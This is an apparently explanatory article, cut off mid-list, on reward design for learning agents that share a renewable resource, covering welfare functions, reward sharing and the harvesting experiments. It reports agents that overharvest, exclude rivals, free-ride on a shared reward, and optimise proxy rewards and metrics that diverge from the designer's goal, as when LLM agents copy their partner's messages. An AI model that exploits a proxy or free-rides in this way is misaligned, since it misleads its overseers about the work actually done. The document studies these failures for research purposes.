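# Reward design for agents that share a resource: group welfare, individual welfare and sustainability

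## A shared resource and agents paid only for what they take

A common-pool resource is hard to keep others out of, and each unit taken leaves less for everyone else. The standard examples are fisheries, groundwater basins, grazing pastures and irrigation systems. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) adds access to geosynchronous orbit. Many of these resources renew themselves, and how much regrows depends on the stock, which is the amount present at a given time. A fleet can keep fishing indefinitely if it leaves enough fish in the water, but if it takes too many, it will find fewer each year and eventually none.

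In 1954 H. Scott Gordon modelled a fishery open to anyone and showed that competition among the boats uses up the surplus the fishery could have yielded. Garrett Hardin's 1968 essay made the problem famous as the tragedy of the commons, and Elinor Ostrom and others later ran laboratory experiments on how institutions change what people take. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026), which gives this history, credits a 1993 paper by Turner with making explicit that artificial agents sharing a limited resource can reproduce the same structure.

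An agent that takes a unit of the resource keeps all of it, but all the agents share the loss of regrowth. As long as an agent's own share of that loss is smaller than its gain, it benefits from taking more, and no agent can save the stock by holding back alone. The theory predicts that the agents will ruin the resource, but human communities fairly often avoid this by organising themselves.

Unlike fishers, software agents have a designer who chooses what counts as success for them. The designer can reward each agent for its own harvest, the group's total, how well the worst-off agent does, an equal division, or the survival of the stock. Experiments usually reward agents for their own harvest, and most of the alternatives are meant to fix the problems this causes.

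### Rewards, returns and Markov games

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts at each step, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to get larger rewards later. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, which is one run of the environment from its starting state to its reset. The agent's policy is the rule it learns for choosing actions based on what it observes.

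Rewards further off usually count for less. The discount factor, written γ, is a number from 0 to 1 by which a reward loses weight for each step it lies in the future. The discounted return is then

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

A reward ten steps away keeps about 35 per cent of its weight with γ = 0.9 and about 90 per cent with γ = 0.99.

A Markov game extends this to several agents. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, a rule that gives the probability of each next state from the current state and all agents' actions, and a separate reward for each agent. In most of the games discussed here, each agent sees only the area around itself. When the agents share a resource, the stock is part of the state, so one agent's harvest changes what the others can earn afterwards.

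As a single agent learns in a fixed environment, its return goes up. This can fail when several agents learn together. Five agents can each become more skilled at harvesting while every one of them earns less. Researchers often treat the other agents as part of the environment. According to *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026), this is legitimate when the others' policies stay fixed. If all the agents are learning, each one's environment keeps changing.

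### Training reward, welfare function and metric

Three numbers turn up in experiments of this kind, and discussions often run them together.

An agent learns from its training reward, which need not match the designer's goal. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) treats the designer and the learning agent as separate parties. The designer has the goal, may observe more than the agent does, and provides rewards and discounts as a means to that goal. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) explains that the reward and the goal differ because a designer's preferences are complicated and hard to write down exactly, so the agent optimises a proxy.

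With several agents, the designer also has to decide how to weigh them against one another. A welfare function does this by turning all the agents' returns into one number to be maximised. Suppose one group of five agents has returns of 60, 10, 10, 10 and 10, and a second group has returns of 20 each. A function that adds up the returns gives 100 for both groups, while one that takes only the lowest return gives 10 for the first and 20 for the second. "Welfare" here means accumulated reward and does not imply that the agents feel anything.

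An evaluator computes the metric after training. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022), a large collection of multi-agent test games, strictly separates the metric from training. Researchers may train their agents almost however they like, and the score is the mean return those agents get when they meet unfamiliar partners. In the collection's cooking games, for instance, researchers may turn on an extra reward during training to help the agents learn, but must set it to zero for the test.

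In *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?* (Caftory, Zemach and colleagues, 2026), the game gives an agent a reward of 1 for each apple it eats. The experimenters choose a social goal, such as a high total, and a metric ranks whole episodes by how well they meet it. A neural network learns from those rankings to assign a value to each step, and the agents train on those values instead of the apple rewards. When the goal was only a high total, one of the two variants of the method achieved it, but equality between the agents, which was not part of the goal, steadily declined.

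Metrics of cooperation can also mislead. *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a faster reimplementation of several such games, uses the number of apples left on the map as a sign of cooperation. The researchers note that this number also stays high when agents harvest nothing, which is also undesirable.

### The model pool

The model pool is a small numerical example for calculating each agent's temptation to take more. Five agents share a pool that holds at most 100 units. In each round, every agent takes some, and what remains then doubles, up to that maximum. If fewer than 5 units remain, the pool collapses and never regrows.

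Suppose each agent takes 10 units a round. Together they take 50, and the remaining 50 double to 100 before the next round. The group can take 50 a round indefinitely, but no more. If each agent takes 11 instead, the stock at the start of successive rounds is 100, 90, 70 and 30, and the agents take the last 30 units in the fourth round. They end up with 195 units between them. Had they each taken 10, they would have 200 units after four rounds and the pool would be full again.

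Now let four agents keep taking 10 and consider the fifth. The others use up 40 units, so the fifth can take the remaining 60 at once and end the game. Or it can take 10 a round indefinitely, which is worth

10 + 10γ + 10γ² + … = 10/(1 − γ).

Restraint is worthwhile only if 10/(1 − γ) is at least 60, which requires γ to be at least 5/6, or about 0.83.

Perhaps the agent could do better by holding back for a while and raiding the pool later? Taking 10 now and 60 in the next round is worth 10 + 60γ, and this exceeds 60 exactly when γ is above 5/6. So an agent above the threshold always gains by putting the raid off another round, and never makes it, while an agent below the threshold raids immediately. (The group as a whole has its own, lower threshold for conserving the pool, a matter for a later section.)

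The length of a round matters for the experiments. A round of the pool stands for the time the stock needs to regrow, so a discount factor applied at each time step compounds over the round. Perolat and colleagues used 0.99 per time step, which seems patient. If regrowth takes 18 steps, this compounds to about 0.835 per round, just above 5/6, and at 19 steps it falls below 5/6.

A known final round also weakens the incentive for restraint, because the agent then has no future harvest to protect. Suppose all five agents expect everyone to grab what they can in the last round, leaving each with 20. In the round before, restraint is worth at most 10 + 20 = 30, compared with 60 for a raid, so the collapse happens earlier.

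Above all, the figure of 5/6 applies only if the other four agents hold back. If one of them takes 60 this round, an agent that still takes only 10 ends up with 10 in total, however patient it is. Game theorists distinguish greed, where an agent gains by exploiting restrained partners, from fear, where an agent loses by holding back when its partners do not. In the model pool, patience removes greed at 5/6 but never removes fear. This fits the older theory that *Draining the Energy Commons* reports, in which agents can keep preserving the resource only when future payoffs carry enough weight. Meeting that condition makes restraint possible but does not guarantee it.

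### Commons Harvest and Clean Up

Most of the evidence on trained agents comes from two grid games. In one, Commons Harvest, agents move around a map and collect apples, each worth a reward of 1. An eaten apple can grow back, with a probability per step that depends on how many other apples are within two squares. In the version used in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018), the probabilities are 0, 0.005, 0.02 and 0.05 for 0, 1, 2 and 3 or more nearby apples. That paper is mainly about agents with a penalty for inequality in their reward.

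An empty spot with three neighbours refills after 20 steps on average, a spot with two after 50, and a spot with one after 200. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, so a patch that agents have thinned out is nearly useless for much of the episode, and a patch they have stripped does not regrow before the reset.

Regrowth rates differ between versions of the game, so comparing raw scores across papers is unwise. With one surviving neighbour, regrowth takes much longer in the version from *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021), which SocialJax keeps, than in the original game. The average wait in the 2021 version is 1,000 steps.

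| Regrowth probability per step, by number of nearby apples | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perolat and colleagues | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| Hughes and colleagues | 0 | 0.005 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Guo and colleagues, *SocialJax* | 0 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

The dilemma arises when a patch is down to its last apple. Leaving that apple keeps the patch alive, so an agent alone on the map has no reason to eat it except near the end of the episode, but an agent that shares the map has a strong reason to eat it because another agent may eat it first.

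In Clean Up, each apple again gives a reward of 1, but the apples grow in an orchard whose yield depends on a separate river. Waste appears in the river with probability 0.5 per step until it covers 40 per cent of the water. Apple growth falls linearly as waste builds up and stops at 40 per cent. In the version by Hughes and colleagues, the river starts saturated with waste, so no agent earns any reward until one of them cleans. Cleaning earns no reward, and because it works only at short range, the cleaner has to leave the orchard while others eat.

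Hughes and colleagues call Commons Harvest a commons dilemma and Clean Up a public goods dilemma. Cooperating in Commons Harvest means holding back from an action that earns reward, while in Clean Up it means taking an action that earns none.

The motives for defecting differ too. Guo, Shi and colleagues mixed agents that had learned to cooperate with agents that had learned only from their own reward, in varying proportions, and compared the average returns. In Harvest the motive was fear. An agent did well to cooperate if everyone else did, but on the open map a single defector could badly hurt all the others, typically by eating the last apple in a patch. This is the model pool above 5/6. In Clean Up the motive was greed. Apples grew only if at least three agents cleaned, and once enough were cleaning, another agent did best by staying in the orchard.

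### Four measures of how a group is doing

Each agent's return gives little information about the group, so Perolat and colleagues proposed four measures, which much of the later work has kept. Let N be the number of agents, T the number of steps in an episode, Rᵢ the undiscounted return of agent i, and E[ ] the average over episodes.

Efficiency is the total of all returns per time step:

U = E[ Σᵢ Rᵢ / T ]

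Equality is one minus the Gini coefficient, a standard index of inequality built from the differences between every pair of agents:

E = 1 − ( Σᵢ Σⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| ) / ( 2N Σᵢ Rᵢ )

It equals 1 when all agents get the same return and 1/N when one of N agents gets everything, so the lowest possible score with five agents is 0.2.

Sustainability is the average time at which rewards arrive. For each agent, let tᵢ be the mean of the time steps at which it received a positive reward; then

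S = E[ (1/N) Σᵢ tᵢ ]

A group that strips the map early has a low S because all its rewards come early.

Peace counts the steps agents spend in play. In the 2017 game an agent can fire a beam that removes another agent for 25 steps. With I equal to 1 whenever an agent is in such a time-out and 0 otherwise,

P = E[ NT − Σᵢ Σₜ I ] / T

which is the average number of agents in play. Caftory and colleagues divide by NT instead, so that their version is a proportion between 0 and 1.

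A ten-round run of the model pool shows how these measures behave. Peace is always at its maximum because no agent in the pool can remove another.

| What the five agents do over ten rounds | Efficiency | Equality | Sustainability | Stock afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each takes 10 every round | 50 | 1 | 5.5 | 100 |
| One takes 60 in round one, the rest take 10 | 10 | 0.6 | 1 | 0 |
| Each takes 20 in round one | 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
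| One takes 46 every round, the rest take 1 | 50 | 0.28 | 5.5 | 100 |
| Nobody takes anything until round ten, then each takes 20 | 10 | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Each takes 10 for nine rounds, then 20 in round ten | 55 | 1 | 5.5 | 0 |

The last two rows show that "sustainability" is an awkward name for this measure. It records when rewards arrive, so a group that waits and then empties the pool scores higher than one that conserves it. The group that empties the pool matches or beats the conserving group on all four measures, even though it leaves nothing behind. This may not matter much in the grid games, which reset after every episode. But anyone who wants the stock to outlast the measurement period has to measure the stock as well.

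### Twelve learners on one map

Perolat and colleagues at DeepMind used these measures to track twelve agents on an open map, each learning independently from the apples it ate. The agents learned with a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that estimates the future value of each available action and trains on a store of past experience.

A single agent was first trained on a small map, where it learned to harvest efficiently and leave enough for regrowth. The algorithm could therefore learn restraint when restraint increased the agent's own reward, so an inability to learn it cannot alone explain what happened with twelve agents.

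Training with twelve agents went through three phases. The first, called naïvety, lasted until about episode 900. The agents at first moved more or less at random and ate apples they happened upon. The stock of apples stayed healthy, and efficiency was close to the highest value it would reach. The agents found no use for the beam and soon stopped firing it.

In the tragedy phase that followed, the agents had become good at finding dense patches and harvested as fast as they could, leaving the stock no time to recover. At the height of this phase, nothing was left to regrow by about step 500 of an episode. At the low point, the group collected less than half as many apples per episode as it had at the start of training, when the agents acted at random.

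From about episode 1,500 efficiency and sustainability rose again, until they slightly exceeded their level before the collapse. The researchers call this phase maturity. The agents had learned to use the beam. Firing it brings no reward and being hit takes none away, but an agent that is hit goes into time-out and cannot eat. At first they fired when apples were scarce, to stop a rival from taking one they could take themselves, and over time they came to fire when apples were more and more plentiful, so peace fell steadily. With several agents in time-out at any moment, the rest could harvest freely without exhausting the map.

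The main support for this reading is a second run without the beam, in which final sustainability was considerably lower and agents often emptied the map before the episode ended. *Gossip Agents* (2026) summarizes the earlier finding the same way, saying that sustainability came from excluding competitors and had little to do with voluntary restraint.

The agents also did not settle on the level of conflict that was best for the group. Late in training, an agent earned more by using the beam than by not using it, whatever mix of the two policies the others had adopted, so all twelve had an incentive to fire. But the average return was highest when seven of the twelve did not use the beam.

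The recovery is less general than the 2017 curves might suggest. Caftory and colleagues reproduced the pattern with DQN, but when they switched to PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a more recent and now more common algorithm, the agents fell into the tragedy and never recovered, regardless of training length or settings. The researchers suspect that this is because PPO learns only from the agents' current behaviour, which soon becomes entirely greedy. PPO agents did escape the tragedy when trained on the learned reward described earlier. The researchers suggest that the past episodes stored to learn that reward may preserve information from before the collapse. Both explanations are plausible guesses. Either way, a designer cannot count on agents learning to sustain the resource after a collapse.

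The PPO agents of Guo, Shi and colleagues did no better when each was trained on its own reward. Their mean return was 0 in Clean Up and 67 on the open Harvest map, where agents with a shared reward reached 420. Language models have the same difficulty. *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight of them on a Harvest variant with hidden rules, where each agent saw only its own score, and every team exhausted the orchard.

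### A territory for one

If the recovery depended on keeping others out, the only agent able to do so should do especially well. Perolat and colleagues tested this by giving the beam to just one of the twelve agents. That agent took over a territory, roaming across a smaller part of the map than the others. It drove them off when they entered and earned more than they did. The stock stayed healthy inside its territory. The other eleven agents had most of the map to themselves and generally depleted the stock there.

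The economics of private ownership predicts this. The agent that holds the territory gets all the future regrowth from an apple it leaves alone, so it benefits from leaving it, as the single agent did on the small map. When one of the other eleven agents leaves an apple, another agent gets it.

In a separate experiment, all twelve agents had the beam, and the researchers varied the map instead. Some maps had walled regions with a single entrance, which one agent can defend. Others had extra entrances or no inner walls. The easier it was to keep others out, the more unequal the returns were. The first agent to learn how to hold a region could get the largest share of the apples for a long time in training. Its lead eventually faded on the map where all regions were equally rich, but the other agents never caught up on the map where one region had denser apples and so regrew faster.

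The maps without inner walls, or with several entrances, showed no such lasting advantage, so exclusion does not have to produce inequality. If agents knock one another out more or less by turns, the pressure on the stock drops and returns can stay fairly even, but inequality builds up when the same agents are always kept out.

### Why a lasting stock can hide an unfair division

Regrowth depends on how much the agents leave behind and where they leave it, not on who took the rest. In the model pool, any division of 50 units a round keeps the stock at 100 forever, even if one agent takes 46 and the other four take 1 each. Compared with equal shares, that split lowers equality from 1 to 0.28 but leaves efficiency, sustainability, peace and the final stock unchanged. An evaluator who checked only that the resource had survived and that the total harvest was as high as the pool allows could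 not tell the two groups apart.

The reverse holds as well. Five agents that take 20 each in the first round have divided the pool perfectly and destroyed it.

In Commons Harvest, excluding other agents saved the stock but could also make returns unequal. When a walled region has only one entrance, an agent can use its beam both to protect its patch and to keep everyone else out. Higher sustainability on such a map is, if anything, a reason to examine the distribution of returns more carefully.

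Something similar happens in Clean Up, though without territory. *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (2025) describes four agents with fixed starting places, two beside the orchard and two nearer the waste. In one training condition, an agent from the orchard side learned to monopolise the apples, while one from the waste side spent most of its time cleaning, which earns no reward in the game.

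## Rewarding every agent for the group's total

The most direct remedy for overharvesting is to reward each agent for everyone's harvest. The utilitarian sum is the welfare function that adds up all agents' returns with equal weight:

W = R₁ + R₂ + … + R_N

Most work on social dilemmas among learning agents measures the collective good by the sum of all the agents' rewards. To train agents on this sum, a designer adds up their rewards at each step and gives every agent the total. Researchers call this a common reward or a team reward.

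Under a common reward all agents have the same return, so no agent can gain by lowering the total. In the model pool with γ = 0.8, an agent that counts only its own harvest raids, because a raid yields 60 units and restraint yields 50 (10 a round, discounted). Under a common reward the same agent holds back, because the group's total is 100 with a raid and 250 with restraint. A common reward also removes the fear motive. If another agent is about to take the last units, they will count towards everyone's reward, so an agent gains nothing by taking them first.

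Agents rewarded for the group's total can still fail to coordinate. Garrido-Merchán points out that a game with a common payoff is an ordinary single-agent problem only for a central planner who chooses everybody's action. Independent learners may each aim at a different optimum. In the model pool, every division of 50 units is equally good for the group's total. Suppose one agent has learned to take 30, expecting the others to take 5 each, while the others have learned to take 10 each. Together they take 70, though none of them had a motive to overharvest, and the 30 units left grow back only to 60.

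### Mixing an agent's own reward with the others'

A designer can also share rewards partially. Let agent i train on

rᵢ + α Σⱼ≠ᵢ rⱼ

so that a unit in another agent's hands is worth α of a unit in its own. With α = 0 the agent cares only about its own harvest, and α = 1 gives the common reward. The added term is often called a prosocial reward. Xu, Braud and colleagues (2026), in *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games*, write the same mix as (1 − α) times the agent's own payoff plus α times the total. A game's altruism level is then the smallest α at which some outcome is both best for the group and stable, meaning that no agent gains by changing its behaviour alone.

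Willis, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, describe the mix as a contract. Each of n agents keeps a share s of its reward and divides the rest equally among the others:

rᵢ′ = s rᵢ + (1 − s)/(n − 1) · Σⱼ≠ᵢ rⱼ

If each agent keeps 1/n of its reward, all agents end up with the same reward, as they do under a common reward. The contract only redistributes rewards that the agents have earned, whereas a designer adds a prosocial reward during training. Separate owners could therefore implement the contract with real payments, provided they can make binding agreements and value the payments equally.

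Social value orientation, a concept from psychology, describes how a person weighs their own outcome against other people's. In reinforcement learning it sets the mix by an angle θ. Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, use

rᵢ cos θ + r̄ sin θ

where r̄ is the average reward of the other agents. At 0° the agent is selfish and at 90° it counts only the others. One might expect the utilitarian sum to lie at 45°, but with five agents it lies at about 76°, because the formula sets an agent's own reward against the average of the other four.

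The same name covers a rather different reward, which McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, introduced:

rᵢ − w · |θ* − arctan(r̄ / rᵢ)|

Here the agent receives its own reward minus a penalty, weighted by w, that applies when the angle defined by the ratio of the others' average reward to its own differs from a target θ*. A target of 45° favours equal rewards, so five agents that deplete the pool at the same speed incur no penalty.

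### How much weight makes restraint pay

In the model pool at γ = 0.8, a raid gains the raider 10 units (60 instead of 50) and costs the group 150 (100 instead of 250). Restraint pays once α × 150 is at least (1 − α) × 10, which requires α to be at least 10/160, or about 0.06. This is an instance of a general rule that Durugkar, Liebman and Stone (2020), in *Balancing Individual Preferences and Shared Objectives in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, derived: the weight on the shared reward must exceed the private gain from defecting, divided by that gain plus the shared loss. For other discount factors the pool requires

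α ≥ (5 − 6γ)/(4γ)

| Discount factor per round | Least weight α on each other agent | Largest share s an agent can keep | Angle θ in the direct mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.83 (5/6) | 0 | 1 | 0° |
| 0.8 | 0.06 | 0.8 | 14° |
| 0.75 | 0.17 | 0.6 | 34° |
| 0.7 | 0.29 | 0.47 | 49° |
| 0.6 | 0.58 | 0.3 | 67° |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 76° |

Agents that are already nearly patient enough therefore need only a little regard for others. At γ = 0.5, even complete sharing of rewards is barely enough.

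These figures assume that the other four agents hold back. If one of them is about to empty the pool, an agent with α below 1 would still rather take the units itself. Partial sharing can remove greed, but removing fear in this pool requires a full common reward. Willis and colleagues count a dilemma as resolved only if cooperation is the best choice whatever the others do. This test is stricter than the altruism level, which requires only one good stable outcome.

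Agents in larger groups have to share more of their rewards. If n agents divide the same pool, each can keep a fraction γ/(n(1 − γ)) of its reward, up to a maximum of 1. At γ = 0.8 that is 80 per cent for five agents, 40 per cent for ten and 4 per cent for a hundred. Willis and colleagues found the same tendency in a many-player Prisoner's Dilemma where defecting earns a player 1 and cooperating gives the other players a total of 3. Two players can keep three-quarters of their rewards, but five can keep only three-sevenths.

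If each player's cooperation benefits just one particular neighbour, the share of reward a player must give away doesn't grow with the group. Each player can keep three-quarters of its reward and give the rest to the neighbour it depends on. This does little to reduce the share given away in a common pool, because what one agent leaves behind benefits all of them.

### Equal totals, unequal shares

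The splits (10, 10, 10, 10, 10) and (30, 5, 5, 5, 5) both add up to 50, so they are equally good by the utilitarian sum, although four of the five agents get half as much under the second. If one agent could turn the same apples into slightly more reward than the others, the sum would be highest when that agent got all the apples. To illustrate the objection, Xu and colleagues say that a strict utilitarian calculation might require a healthy person to donate a kidney to a stranger, because the stranger gains more than the donor loses. They propose replacing the sum with proportional fairness, and a later section compares the two.

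A defender of the sum can reply that the designer should make the total as large as possible and divide it afterwards. This works if agents can transfer rewards to one another. In the Clean Up experiments in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025), one of seven agents became a full-time cleaner after training with reward exchange. It harvested nothing but received part of the reward for every apple the others ate. Suppose each agent keeps 25 per cent of its own reward and splits the rest equally among the others. If the six harvesters eat equal amounts, the cleaner gets about 86 per cent of what each harvester gets, which seems tolerable. But if the sharing exists only in the training signal and the apples stay with whoever picked them, the cleaner's owner gets nothing. Even with real transfers, the arrangement that needs the least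 transfer may not be fair, as Willis and colleagues acknowledge.

McKee and colleagues found early evidence that a group can earn a high total but divide it unequally. They trained populations of 30 agents, drawing five at a time to play 1,000-step episodes of Clean Up and of HarvestPatch, a version of Commons Harvest in which the apples grow in separate patches. In HarvestPatch, altruistic populations, those with a target angle of 90°, collected 1,553 on average, compared with 588 for selfish ones. To the researchers' surprise, the altruistic populations were also less equal than most of the others, with rewards concentrated in a few agents. This is indirect evidence against rewarding the utilitarian sum, because a 90° target is not quite the same as that sum. In a 2026 experiment discussed later, though, the most productive team left its poorest member with nothing.

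### Reward for other agents' work

The other objection is that a common reward makes it hard for an agent to learn which of its actions helped, because it receives the same reward whether it did the work or watched. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. As a result, some agents learn to do almost nothing while the others earn the reward, which is the lazy-agent problem.

Larger groups have more trouble learning from a shared reward. If all agents' harvests fluctuate independently and by similar amounts, each agent's behaviour accounts for roughly a fifth of the variation in the reward in a group of five, and a hundredth in a group of a hundred. The rest is noise to the agent, so in a larger group it needs much more experience to detect the same effect. An agent may also stop trying, because while it is still unskilled, its experiments may get in the way of skilled partners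 and lower the shared reward.

Idle agents are not always a problem, though. After the seven agents in the 2025 Harvest experiment had reached a full team reward, they still collected less than a single agent alone on the map. Willis and colleagues note that all seven would have been better off if one had followed the solo policy while the other six stood in an empty corner. Where the stock limits the harvest, extra agents may add nothing, and an objective that counts only the total does not penalize idleness unless the missing work would have raised that total, as cleaning does.

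The problem also occurs in language models. In *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) studied pairs in which one agent plans and the other carries out the reasoning. Every turn received the same reward, based on the final answer. To measure an agent's contribution, they blocked the model's attention to one of that agent's messages and recorded how much the next message changed. Before training, both agents contributed substantially. Afterwards, the reasoning agent often just copied or summarised what its partner had written, and accuracy on a set of mathematics problems fell from 75.0 to 74.4 per cent.

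The training formula also contributed to the laziness, alongside the shared reward. It divided by the number of turns, which favoured short exchanges and hence empty replies. Removing that term reduced the laziness but did not eliminate it. A fuller remedy, which included credit for each message's estimated influence on the next, brought accuracy to 78.4 per cent. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) lists free-riding under shared reward among five recurring failures of such teams.

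### Estimating each agent's contribution

One reply keeps the utilitarian sum as the goal and gives each agent a cleaner signal of its own effect. A difference reward pays agent i the total minus what the total would have been without it:

Dᵢ = W(everyone) − W(everyone except i)

In the model pool at γ = 0.8, the other four agents would earn 200 between them if the fifth took nothing. If the fifth shows restraint, the total is 250, so its difference reward is 50. If it raids, the total falls to 100 and its difference reward is −100. The gap between the two choices is 150, the same as under the common reward, but the difference reward excludes the 200 units that the agent had no part in producing. Since the subtracted term does not depend on what agent i does, the agent's incentives still match the group's.

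The hard part of computing a difference reward is knowing what would have happened without the agent. In the pool this takes one line of arithmetic, but in a grid game someone has to rerun the episode or train a model to estimate it. The idea is old, but researchers are still extending it. Thakar, for instance, is adapting it to agents with several conflicting objectives.

Value decomposition, which dates from the late 2010s, addresses the same problem inside the learning algorithm. A value decomposition network (VDN) estimates the group's future return as a sum of separate terms, one per agent, each based on what that agent sees and does. The agents train together on the common reward, and afterwards each acts on its own term. When Guo and colleagues tested VDN in SocialJax, it beat individual rewards in several games, including all three Harvest maps, but they judged it too simple for the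 harder dilemmas. In Clean Up, for example, one agent's cleaning is worth a great deal when two others are already cleaning and nearly nothing when it cleans alone, so its value cannot be a fixed amount added to theirs.

Neither method does anything about distribution. Both help agents reach a high total, including one that a few of them collect.

### Keeping part of the individual reward

The simpler response is to keep part of each agent's own reward. Durugkar and colleagues found early support for this in 2020. In their test, four predators on a 10-by-10 grid had to surround one prey, and each trained on a blend of a shared reward for the catch and an individual reward for following its own preferred style. The best blends they found put only 9 to 35 per cent of the weight on the shared reward. Teams trained on them caught the prey in about 18 steps, less than half the time the strongest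 baseline took.

This result is weaker evidence for partial mixing in a commons than it appears. Three of the four preferred styles were working methods of catching prey, so the individual rewards gave agents useful information about the task. In Commons Harvest, by contrast, an individual reward for apples conflicts with the group's interest. The researchers' theory predicted that individual preferences would at best do no harm, and they did not explain why the result differed.

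A more relevant test comes from SocialJax, in which Guo and colleagues trained PPO agents with five values of α in nine games. Four of the games show how much the best value of α varies. In Gift Refinement, agents can give each other tokens, which become more valuable once received.

| Mean return by weight α on each other agent | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Up | 0 | 1,260 | 1,780 | 1,310 | 970 |
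| Harvest, open map | 67 | 70 | 283 | 393 | 420 |
| Harvest, two rooms with one entrance each | 71 | 191 | 311 | 323 | 338 |
| Gift Refinement | 105 | 184 | 299 | 342 | 505 |

In Clean Up, the half-and-half mix earned almost twice as much as the common reward. The researchers' explanation is that some individual incentive makes credit easier to assign, which fits the table but does not rule out other explanations. In Gift Refinement, any retained self-interest lowered the group's total. Setting α = 0.25 barely changed the results on the open Harvest map but had a larger effect on the map with rooms. This is what we would expect if fear drives the dilemma, since walls limit what a single defector can destroy. Guo and colleagues conclude that the open map requires a common reward, but this depends on their rule of accepting only mixes within 5 per cent of the best, and the difference between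 393 and 420 is smaller than the variation between training runs.

They also tested social value orientation in McKee's target-angle form. On the open Harvest map the returns were 80 at 0°, 68 at 45° and 255 at 90°. In Clean Up they were close to 0, 51 and 1,411. Equal overharvesting already meets the 45° target, which helps explain the poor results there. At 90° the agents did better than those given a common reward in Clean Up but clearly worse in Harvest, where some avoided picking apples so that others could have them. On the open map they left about 38 apples standing on average, compared with 24 under a common reward, and some of that restraint was wasteful.

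The earlier experiments by McKee and colleagues suggest that agents need not all have the same mix. In Clean Up, the best populations, whose target angles varied around an average of 75°, collected 1,939, while uniformly altruistic populations collected 564. Agents in the uniform populations tended to clean regardless of who else was in the group. In HarvestPatch, however, the uniformly altruistic populations did better.

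In 2025, Willis and colleagues went on to look for the least sharing that works in trained agents. They started with one agent and added others up to seven, training each only on its own reward. In Harvest, groups of two to four did well, but groups of five or more stripped the map. As the group grew, each agent bore a smaller part of the loss from overharvesting. The researchers then lowered s, the share of its own reward that each agent kept, in stages while continuing to train the same agents. They repeated the whole process with five random starts. In Harvest, the mean total was 295 when agents kept 33 per cent and 540 when they kept 29 per cent, and it did not improve further below that. In Clean Up, the threshold was about 25 per cent. The thresholds of 29 and 25 per cent correspond to α of about 0.4 and 0.5, well short of the common reward.

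In new groups trained from agents that had learned alone, the threshold share gave better results than the team reward in both games. Groups with slightly less sharing than the threshold also learned to cooperate, but more slowly. The thresholds are therefore best read as the sharing needed to get an already selfish group to cooperate, and a group that has never overharvested may need less.

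## Rewarding improvement for the worst-off agent

The rewards described so far all aim at a high total, and one agent may end up with almost none of it. A designer who wants to prevent this can maximise the lowest return instead:

W = min(R₁, R₂, …, R_N)

This welfare function is maximin, which some researchers call egalitarian welfare. It ranks the split (10, 10, 10, 10, 10) above (30, 5, 5, 5, 5) because the lowest return is 10 rather than 5. It also ranks (11, 40, 40, 40, 40) above 10 each, since it allows any inequality that raises the lowest return. In the model pool, maximin leads to equal shares only because units can pass from one agent to another without loss.

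If every agent trains on the lowest return in the group, none has an incentive to raid the pool. With γ = 0.8, a lone raid would leave the other four agents with returns of 10 each, so every agent's reward would fall from 50 to 10.

Maximin ignores everything above the lowest return. It ranks (8, 8, 8, 8, 8) and (8, 8, 8, 8, 18) as equally good, although the second gives one agent ten more units without reducing anyone else's return. Leximin refines maximin by breaking such ties. It sorts each list of returns from lowest to highest and compares the lowest returns, then the next lowest if those are equal, and so on. Here the first four comparisons tie and the last one favours the second list. Even under leximin, no gain at a later position in the sorted list can make up for a loss at an earlier one.

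### Other uses of the word

In game theory, an agent's maximin value, or security value, is the most it can guarantee itself whatever the others do. Garrido-Merchán shows how this differs from the highest return possible for the worst-off agent, using a Prisoner's Dilemma where two cooperators get 3 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 5 while its partner gets 0. An agent can guarantee itself 1 by defecting, but the worst-off agent's return reaches its maximum of 3 when both cooperate.

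Maximising security value and maximising maximin welfare also conflict in the model pool. If agents that grab at the same time split the stock equally, an agent can guarantee itself 20 units by grabbing immediately, and the others can limit it to 20 by doing the same. So an agent that maximises its security value destroys the pool, while maximin welfare at γ = 0.8 favours taking 10 a round.

Maximin is also a rule for choice under uncertainty, in which a person picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, Rawls (1974) called this rule and the maximin criterion of fairness "two very different things". They are easy to confuse because he uses the rule of choice to support principles of justice in his best-known argument.

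### Rawls's argument

John Rawls published the argument in *A Theory of Justice* in 1971. Following the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, it goes roughly like this:

1. Principles of justice apply first to a society's basic institutions, such as its constitution, its property law and its economic system. These shape everyone's prospects, and nobody can realistically opt out of them.
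2. Such principles are fair if free and equal people would agree to them in a fair situation.
3. In a fair situation, the parties do not know their own talents, class, religion or idea of a good life, so they cannot favour themselves. They do know general facts about economics and psychology. Rawls calls this the veil of ignorance.
4. Whatever their plans turn out to be, the parties want an adequate share of rights, opportunities, income and wealth.
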